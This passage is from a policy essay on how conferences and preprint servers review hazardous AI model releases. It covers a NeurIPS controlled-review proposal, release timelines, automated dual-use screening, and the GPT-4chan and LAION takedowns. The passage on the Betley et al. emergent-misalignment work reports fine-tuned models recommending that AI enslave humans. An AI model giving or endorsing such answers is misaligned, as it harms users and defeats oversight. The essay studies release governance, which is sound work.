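NeurIPS would begin by adding five questions to its checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers in the controlled tier. Authors would send their files to an outside host, and panel members would examine them and test hazardous models in the host's secure environment. The host would log every visit and forbid local copies, which is much stricter than giving reviewers a link to a ZIP file. The host would know the authors' names, but the panel would not.

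The suggested hosts are the government AI safety institutes of countries such as the UK, the US and Japan, independent evaluators such as METR, and university laboratories with secure facilities. NeurIPS would choose among them by subject, sending a claim about biological weapons to an institute with the right expertise and one about hacking to METR or a similar group. Choosing by subject makes sense, but the proposal assumes the hosts will take part. These organisations have their own work, and a conference cannot require them to take on more.

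The hosts would also pay for the secure infrastructure and, ideally, the panel's fees, which the NeurIPS Foundation would cover if no host could. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 200 to 300 hours of panel time for five papers, or 40 to 60 hours per paper, but give no budget for the infrastructure. By comparison, the biosecurity organisation IBBIS received an endowment before it took on long-term responsibility for one team's files.

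The pilot would be far too small to cover hazardous models in general. A rough guess based on the 2023 flags is that about 130 NeurIPS submissions a year release one, so the pilot's five papers would be about 4% of them. Reviewing all 130 at the same depth would take 5,200 to 7,800 hours. The proposal includes ways to expand, such as having a single expert review some papers, but claims about the most serious dangers would still need the full panel.

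A more basic limitation is that Vishwarupe and colleagues designed the tiers for safety claims, not for dangerous weights. A paper is in scope if it makes a safety claim about a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or if it reports any test for certain dangerous abilities: autonomous hacking, self-replication, strategic deception, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A paper releasing a voice cloner would usually be out of scope. One releasing a small chat model without refusals would be in scope only if it reported one of these tests, which could tempt its authors to skip them. A biological design model is borderline, because a paper that tests for help with weapons is in scope but the underlying definition is about general-purpose models.

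Even for papers in scope, the panel would judge whether the evidence supports the claim and would have no say over who can download the model. A team could send its tests to the panel in confidence and post the weights publicly the same day. The proposed penalties are mostly for authors who claim more secrecy than they need, and none is specifically for releasing something that belonged in the controlled tier.

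NeurIPS could still adopt only the hosting arrangements. If an ethics reviewer needed to know how dangerous a model was, the authors could send it to a host, where the reviewer could test it. This would protect the copy under review but not the copies on the authors' cluster.

### The release of a deliberately misaligned model

The best-known deliberately misaligned model comes from work by Jan Betley and colleagues, first posted as a preprint in February 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment. The work appeared at ICML in 2025, and a later version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

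The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights stayed at the company. The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32.8 billion parameters, and published the altered weights, which take up about 66 gigabytes.

The model's Hugging Face page, *Qwen Coder Insecure*, has a three-sentence description that identifies the paper, the original model and the training data, and includes a warning that the model "is not suited for production workloads". The description sets no conditions on who may use the model and gives no advice on storing it. One saved version of the page also shows a Hugging Face warning that the structured metadata, where authors normally state a licence, is empty or missing.

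The file history of Emergent Misalignment's *Qwen-Coder-Insecure*, hosted under the team's account, shows that someone copied the files from a different Hugging Face account, so at least two copies existed on the site. It doesn't indicate whether the earlier copy was public or who had access to it.

The *Nature* article's data and code availability statements direct readers to GitHub and an archived copy of the code on Zenodo. They list the training data and the models the team started from, but not where to find the fine-tuned weights. A referee who read only these statements would not have learned that a fine-tuned model was available for download.

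Nature's *Peer Review File* contains two rounds of referee reports. One referee asked in both rounds for defences against the problem and remained unconvinced after the second, partly because the team had not tested any. In the first round, a referee wrote that the code was well documented but that nobody had tried to run it, and in the second, a referee confirmed that it ran. No referee discussed how the weights were stored, who could download them, or whether the team should have released them.

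This is probably because of what the journal asked. The reports have a heading for remarks on code availability but none for model weights. The referee who wanted defences was clearly thinking about risk and, if prompted, might have looked for the model's page. By then the model had been public for months. The team had posted the weights on 25 February, and one second-round report mentions the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which happened in July 2025.

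Other people also had copies of the model. A second user's page on Hugging Face has the same description, and Featherless' *Qwen-Coder-Insecure* (2025) is a commercial host's page for a compressed version half the size. About two months after release, the team's own Hugging Face page showed the number 563 beside the model, probably its downloads in the previous month.

Open release was reasonable in this case. The model is much less dangerous than a tool for designing viruses, and one referee noted that on a larger set of questions, models other than GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 3% of the time or less. Releasing the weights also had scientific value. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned the same kind of Qwen model on insecure code, its version did not give misaligned answers to the original test questions, and the group did not know why. Researchers who want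 to find out why the two models differ need the original weights, not just instructions for making a new model.

Vetted access would also have met that need, with some delay and paperwork. The team may have weighed the two options before uploading the file, but it did not explain its choice in the model's description or the article's availability statements, and the referees did not ask for its reasons.

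## What review can still change once a preprint and its weights are public

The misaligned Qwen model had been public for months when *Nature*'s referees assessed it. NeurIPS and TMLR also let authors put their work online before or during review. If an ethics reviewer objects once the work is public, the conference or journal can still change the paper and put pressure on its authors, but it can't control the copies other people have made.

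### Twenty weeks of downloads

Suppose a group publicly posted the weights of a hazardous model on 6 May 2026, the deadline for full papers at NeurIPS. The table counts the days from then, using the NeurIPS 2026 schedule.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the weights went online |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reviewers start work | 29 May | 23 |
| Ethics reviewers start work | 6 July | 61 |
| Authors read the reviews | 22 July | 77 |
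| Discussion with authors ends | 3 August | 89 |
| NeurIPS announces its decisions | 24 September | 141 |
| Main conference opens in Sydney | 8 December | 216 |

A technical reviewer could have flagged the paper in late May, but the authors would not have seen the concern until 22 July, 11 weeks after they posted the model. The conference could not have made acceptance depend on restricting access until 24 September, 20 weeks after the upload. The chairs could have written to the authors sooner in an emergency, but the schedule has no step for this.

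The misaligned Qwen model had 563 downloads in what was probably a single month. At that rate, the group's model would have had about 1,400 downloads before the authors read their reviews and about 2,600 before the decision. Some of these would be repeat downloads by the same person or program. But one person with a copy can repost it, so by September the conference would be unable to stop even a much less popular model from spreading.

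### How many authors post before review ends

Many authors post their papers before they receive reviews. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, looked at when papers submitted to ICML in 2023 appeared on arXiv. Over 25% were there before the submission deadline, and over 50% before the authors received their reviews. These figures are an aside in a study of how authors rank their own papers. They may count only submissions that reached arXiv, in which case the shares of all submissions would be lower.

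*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that 1,083 ICLR submissions, 19.59% of the total, were on arXiv before the conference announced its decisions. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), Jung, Pyeon and colleagues matched about half of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 (14,012 of 28,086) to an arXiv paper, but that count includes papers posted after the decision.

Security researchers seem to post preprints less often. *TopVenues* (2026) reports matching preprints for 742 of 2,537 papers (29.2%) from four leading security conferences in 2024 and 2025. The search covered only arXiv's security category, so it would have missed papers filed under machine learning.

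These figures cover papers and don't show how often authors post the weights at the same time. Some groups post a preprint but release the model only after acceptance, which gives reviewers a chance to influence the release.

NeurIPS allows preprints so that authors can get a public date-stamp and share their work quickly. The date matters for credit. For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS generally counted papers that appeared after 1 March as contemporaneous and would not reject a submission because of them. A group that waits for a decision before posting anything risks another group publishing the same idea first. But the paper alone establishes the date, so a group with a hazardous model can post the preprint immediately and withhold the weights until after the ethics review, with little effect on its claim to priority.

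Authors may worry that reviewers will think less of a paper that comes with nothing to download. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted 43.96% of submissions with code, data or other supplementary material, compared with 32.54% of those without. Stronger groups may share more, so the gap doesn't prove that sharing helps, but authors who see the numbers could still reasonably decide to include everything they have.

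NeurIPS sets one limit on publicity during review. "Aggressive advertising" of a submission may break its anonymity rules, so a group could violate them by promoting its model on social media but not by quietly posting the weights.

Reviewers sometimes find the preprint of a paper they are reviewing. In a 2021 survey of reviewers at ICML and at EC, a conference on economics and computation, more than a third admitted to searching online for a paper they had been assigned (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022). NeurIPS does not treat coming across a preprint as a conflict of interest, so a reviewer who comes across a public download page for the model's weights can flag it and keep reviewing the paper.

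### What preprint servers check

A preprint server receives a paper before the public can read it, so it could in principle block a dangerous one. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers screened or moderated papers to some extent before posting them.

Most machine-learning preprints go to arXiv, where volunteer experts check that a submission is original, scholarly and in the right category. arXiv's published reasons for declining a paper include plagiarism, poor language and offensive images, but not dual use. arXiv says the list is incomplete, and it can refuse any submission at its discretion. A well-written paper that links to a chat model that never refuses requests would meet all the listed standards.

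Biologists mostly use bioRxiv, which checks for harm more directly. According to bioRxiv (2022), staff first check a manuscript's format, scope and originality. A volunteer who runs a research group then considers whether it is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. Staff discuss doubtful cases with the server's founders or outside advisers, and can tell authors to go through peer review first. About 5% of submissions fail to meet the criteria for posting, for any reason, and screening usually takes 24 to 48 hours.

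As an example of harm, bioRxiv gives a paper disputing the link between tobacco and cancer, where the danger is that readers might believe a false claim. A biological design model is dangerous because it works, so a volunteer looking for false or alarming claims could easily pass it.

medRxiv, bioRxiv's sister server for health research, explicitly lists dual-use research of concern among the material it screens for. It typically takes two to four days. Two or three extra days would be a small price for catching a dangerous paper, but the screeners would need to understand the model, and a volunteer who studies frog development may not.

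Servers can also exclude a whole class of papers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, bioRxiv and medRxiv received many doubtful papers that used computers to predict which existing drugs would treat the disease. The two servers decided to refuse all predictions of COVID treatments that had no laboratory evidence, according to *The Story behind the Science*, a history of the servers. A server could similarly refuse papers that link to unrestricted weights for models that design viruses. Such a rule would be easier to apply than a general question about harm, since a screener would only need to recognise the type of model and try the link.

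Even the strictest preprint server controls only the manuscript. The weights are usually on another company's site, and if the server refuses a preprint, its authors can leave the model there and post the paper on a personal website.

### An automated search for dual-use preprints

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find risky preprints on bioRxiv. It searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for names of dangerous organisms, laboratory techniques and policy terms from US and international control lists. The search picked out 2,361, or 4.5%.

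OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these papers from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens altered in ways that could cause a pandemic, and five covered sensitive details such as production methods. GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, and the team flagged a paper if its average score reached 3 on any criterion.

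| Result for the 1,000 preprints | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 |
| Flagged for dual-use research of concern | 114 |
| Flagged for pandemic potential | 142 |
| Flagged for sensitive details | 53 |
| Flagged in all three groups | 13 |

The abstract mentions screening about 52,000 preprints, but more than 50,000 of them only went through a keyword search. GPT-4.1 read 1,000 of the 2,361 papers that matched a keyword. If it had read the other 1,361 and flagged them at the same rate, it would have flagged about 550 in total, or 1% of the two years' preprints. For comparison, people flagged 5.48% of submissions to NeurIPS in 2024 for ethical concerns of all kinds.

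The most important missing number is the system's error rate. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did no large-scale human checking, so nobody knows how many of the 232 papers would worry a biosecurity expert or how many dangerous papers the system missed. They scored 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had not picked out and 500 random arXiv papers, and the averages were close to zero, at 0.020 and 0.001 respectively. This shows that the system can tell a virus paper from an unrelated one, but not whether it can do the harder job of telling a dangerous virus paper from a harmless one.

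The scores were also not very stable. The team measured agreement between repeated runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule is to rely on results only when alpha is at least 0.80. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria. The study also labels some criteria inconsistently. For example, it calls the fourth "altered host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility" in another, so the results for individual criteria deserve little weight.

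GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one would probably score papers more consistently. But the keyword search would still miss a paper on a general protein design tool if its abstract named no pathogen, so the model would never score it. The system also processed only titles and abstracts, so it could not have detected a download link in the body of a paper.

To avoid this problem, Sharma and colleagues suggest that servers let authors declare dual-use content by ticking a box when they submit. Servers could add a second box for papers that come with a trained model anyone can download. Dishonest authors could leave it blank, but screeners would at least know which of the other papers to check by hand.

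### What a venue can do after release

Conferences and journals still have several powers once a model is public, but most of them affect only the paper.

| What the venue does | Effect on the paper | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Requires edits | The final version discusses the risk | None |
| Makes acceptance depend on restricted access | The paper appears if the authors comply | No new downloads from the authors' page |
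| Rejects the paper | It does not appear at that venue | None |
| Refuses an award | It gets less publicity | Perhaps fewer new downloads |
| Revokes publication later | It loses its published status | None |
| Bars later papers from using the model | None | Less reason for researchers to download it |

Only conditional acceptance directly affects who can get the model, and it works only while the authors still want the paper published. NeurIPS authors can withdraw a submission at any time, so a group that objects to a condition can withdraw and leave its preprint and download page unchanged.

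Rejection gives the authors no reason to restrict anything, though it may reduce interest in the work. In Su and colleagues' data on ICML 2023, among papers that their authors had ranked highest, accepted papers averaged 755 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and rejected papers averaged 90. Much of this gap must be due to quality, since better papers are more popular and more likely to be accepted. Some rejected papers still became influential. ICML had rejected seven of the 22 papers in the sample with more than 150 citations.

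Revoking a paper's published status mainly punishes its authors, though the threat of it might make authors more careful next time. The preprint generally stays online. medRxiv lets authors withdraw a paper, but it keeps the original available with a "Withdrawn" watermark and removes papers completely only in extremely rare cases, for legal or safety reasons. An announced arXiv paper also becomes part of the permanent record.

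People who download the model may never learn that anyone objected. NeurIPS does not publicly label submissions that reviewers have flagged. If it rejects the paper, the submission and reviews stay private unless the authors choose to publish them. This protects authors from unfair suspicion, since many flags turn out to be mistaken, but it can also keep a well-founded warning from the public.

The site that hosts the model can do more than the conference, because it can disable the download page immediately. But NeurIPS requires everyone involved in reviewing to keep the whole process confidential. A program chair who told Hugging Face about a dangerous submission could break the conference's rules, even if the model's page was already public. NeurIPS could add an exception that lets program chairs report a public model to its host without revealing that the paper is under review.

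### Two takedowns

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, an open language model fine-tuned on years of posts from 4chan's notoriously offensive politics board. He had also used it to run bots that posted on the board. Within days, Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, restricted access and then disabled downloads. By then other people had copies, and the model was soon available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive.

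No conference could have acted that quickly. At NeurIPS in 2026, even the technical reviewers would not have started reading until 23 days after an upload on deadline day. Yet Hugging Face's quick action only made the model less convenient to find. A stricter ethics review would not have stopped GPT-4chan, because it was a YouTube project, not a conference submission.

The German non-profit LAION created LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to images, with captions, for training image generators. The paper describing it appeared in the datasets track of NeurIPS 2022 and won one of the track's awards for outstanding papers. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

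By then, the dataset had been public for more than a year and a half. Developers had already trained models on parts of it, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, and taking down the links did not change those models. At most, refusing the award would have reduced publicity for the dataset. The problem was also hard to see from the paper, since finding it required checking images against databases of known abuse material. Ordinary reviewers cannot do this, and in many countries they are not legally allowed to try.

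However, the withdrawal affected later research because, under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should no longer use a dataset that its creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise it. The original LAION-5B therefore became much less useful to anyone who wanted to publish at NeurIPS, including people who still had a copy.

The Code has no equivalent rule for withdrawn models. Adding one would give researchers a reason to delete their copies and use a safer version, though it would not deter a criminal. The rule should have the same exception for audits, since safety researchers sometimes need to study the dangerous version.

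### What authors changed after ICLR turned them down

Authors usually submit rejected papers to another venue, and Nishi and colleagues studied whether authors address the ethical concern first. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They searched 185,194 reviews and found 2,498 flagged papers, all from 2022 or later because their 2021 data contained no flags.

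Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. The team searched a database of publications for later versions, ranked the candidates by how closely their titles, authors and abstracts matched, and kept the 601 best matches. They read each pair and accepted 446 as the same project. They then found the concern in the original reviews and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

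| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share of 446 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible that related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83% of cases, authors either did nothing about the concern or only described the work differently. In the other 17%, they made a real change, such as adding a safety test, getting approval for research on people, removing identifying details, or changing who could access the data or how they released it.

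Nishi and colleagues do not give a separate figure for changes to release. They count release and access as procedures, along with consent and oversight, so at most 71 of the 446 papers (15.9%) changed release or access, and probably far fewer did. That number would include papers releasing datasets as well as models, and authors who restricted a model after posting it openly would have left earlier copies in circulation.

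The 83% figure makes authors look somewhat worse than they are, because some flags are mistaken and require no change. If about 35% were mistaken, as the ethics reviews at NeurIPS in 2021 suggest, about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem. If all 76 substantive changes were among those 290, authors would still have fixed only about 26% of the papers that needed it.

The study also has no comparison group. Authors revise their methods for many reasons between submissions, and some of the 76 might have made the same change without a flag. Tracking similar unflagged papers would have shown how often this happens. Four team members did the coding and met regularly to agree on standards, but they do not report how often they disagreed.

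The study leaves out another 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers because the team could not confirm a later version of them. Some authors may have dropped a project because of the flag, which would be the strongest possible effect of ethics review, and the study would have missed it. Others may not have published the paper yet, or may have changed it so much that the search failed. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to do what the conference asked.

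The team read the full review histories of 25 papers to find out why authors acted as they did. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Some argued that the reviewer did not understand the conventions of their field. The team chose the 25 cases to cover different outcomes, so the sample cannot show how common this behaviour is.

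Only three of the 25 researchers invited to an interview agreed. One saw peer review as mostly a way "to filter out papers" and had mainly added a table and more metrics. Another accepted several criticisms and recruited 5,000 people to relabel data, but also cut a disputed part of the work completely because computer science reviewers had focused on it. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". Three people cannot represent the researchers behind more than a thousand papers, though their comments fit the pattern in the resubmissions.

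### Should a flag follow the paper?

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors who resubmit a flagged paper should tell the new venue, in confidence, the category of the concern and whether they changed the research or disagreed with the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the issue. The technical reviewers and area chairs would not learn about the earlier review, so it could not lower the paper's scores.

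In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a second committee flagged only about 13% of the papers that the first had flagged, so authors who ignore a concern and resubmit elsewhere have a good chance of never hearing about it again. If they disclosed the concern when resubmitting, the second venue would look at it even if its own reviewers missed it.

The extra work seems manageable. If ICLR's 1,100 flagged papers from 2026 are rejected or withdrawn at the same rate as in the whole dataset, about 820 could carry a flag to another venue. The team traced 24% of such papers to a later version, which would be about 200 of the 820. By the earlier estimate, NeurIPS's ethics reviewers could have done about 840 more reviews in 2025. One conference could therefore review all 820 papers once, and in practice they would be spread over several venues and years.

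Enforcement would be harder. ICLR's reviews are public, so another conference could search them for flags that authors had failed to mention. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so conferences would have to share lists of flagged papers or trust authors to disclose the flags.

Technical reviewers might also flag fewer papers if they knew that a flag would carry over to the authors' next venue. A fair system would therefore carry over only concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed. This would spare authors from answering the same mistaken complaint at every conference and further reduce the work.

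For a hazardous model, the disclosure should also include when the weights went online and whether access has changed since the paper was flagged. Otherwise, authors could truthfully report that they had revised the paper while anyone could still download the same weights.

### Reviewing a project before it is finished

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review the ethics of a project at an early stage, and to make this a condition for submitting the full paper. Reviewers could then comment before the researchers collect data or run experiments.

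Early review would help most with biological design models, because a reviewer's suggestion to filter the training data is useful only before training starts. For a chat model without refusals, the important decision is who gets the weights, so advice a week before the upload would be early enough.

NeurIPS currently asks for an abstract two days before the full paper. A useful early review would have to happen months sooner, when many groups do not yet know which conference they will submit to or whether the project will work. They may also be reluctant to describe an unpublished idea to possible competitors. NeurIPS has far too few ethics reviewers to look at every project.

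Conferences could make the requirement more practical by limiting early review to groups that plan to release a model of a listed type, such as one that designs viruses or imitates voices. They could also accept each other's reviews so that authors need not choose a venue in advance. Groups that never submit to a conference would still be outside the system, as Kilcher was. Universities and funders would reach more of these groups because they are involved before the work begins.

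### Does late review still do some good?

The best argument for late review is that authors may behave differently because they expect it. A student who expects a question about safeguards might put a model behind an access form before submitting. Reviewers would then have no reason to raise the issue, so this success would not show up in counts of flags and rejections.

There is little evidence of how often authors take precautions because they expect ethics review. In six of the 25 ICLR histories that Nishi and colleagues read, the apparent response to the ethics flag was something the authors were already doing, though they may have had other reasons for doing it. In the NeurIPS 2021 sample, only five of 231 impact statements described a measure already in place. NeurIPS could test the idea directly by sending half of its authors a reminder about gated release well before the deadline,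 then comparing how many in each half had posted unrestricted weights by the day they submitted.

Late review can also influence the next version of a model. Old models lose much of their appeal as better ones appear, so a group that released its first model openly can still do some good by vetting users of a more capable successor. Developers sometimes replace a public release with a safer one, as LAION did with its cleaned dataset, although outside researchers prompted that change, not a conference. Some authors in the ICLR study also changed access or release after a flag, but there is no separate count of these changes, so this is weak evidence.

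In such cases, authors should put the restriction on the download page as well as in the paper, so that it applies whichever version of the paper a reader has found. Preprint servers keep earlier versions available, and medRxiv warns that some journals ask authors not to post versions with changes made in response to peer review. An old preprint could therefore still link to an open download long after the published paper describes an access form.

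Finally, review could gradually change what researchers consider normal. Impact statements spread from NeurIPS to other conferences, but it is less clear that researchers made a habit of writing them, since only about a third of accepted NeurIPS papers had one in 2021, once they were optional. The ICLR authors who dropped their concessions after rejection also seem to have made them more to improve their scores than to follow a shared standard. Nobody appears to have measured whether norms for releasing models are changing. NeurIPS could start by using the checklists it already publishes to count how many accepted papers each year release a model with restricted access.
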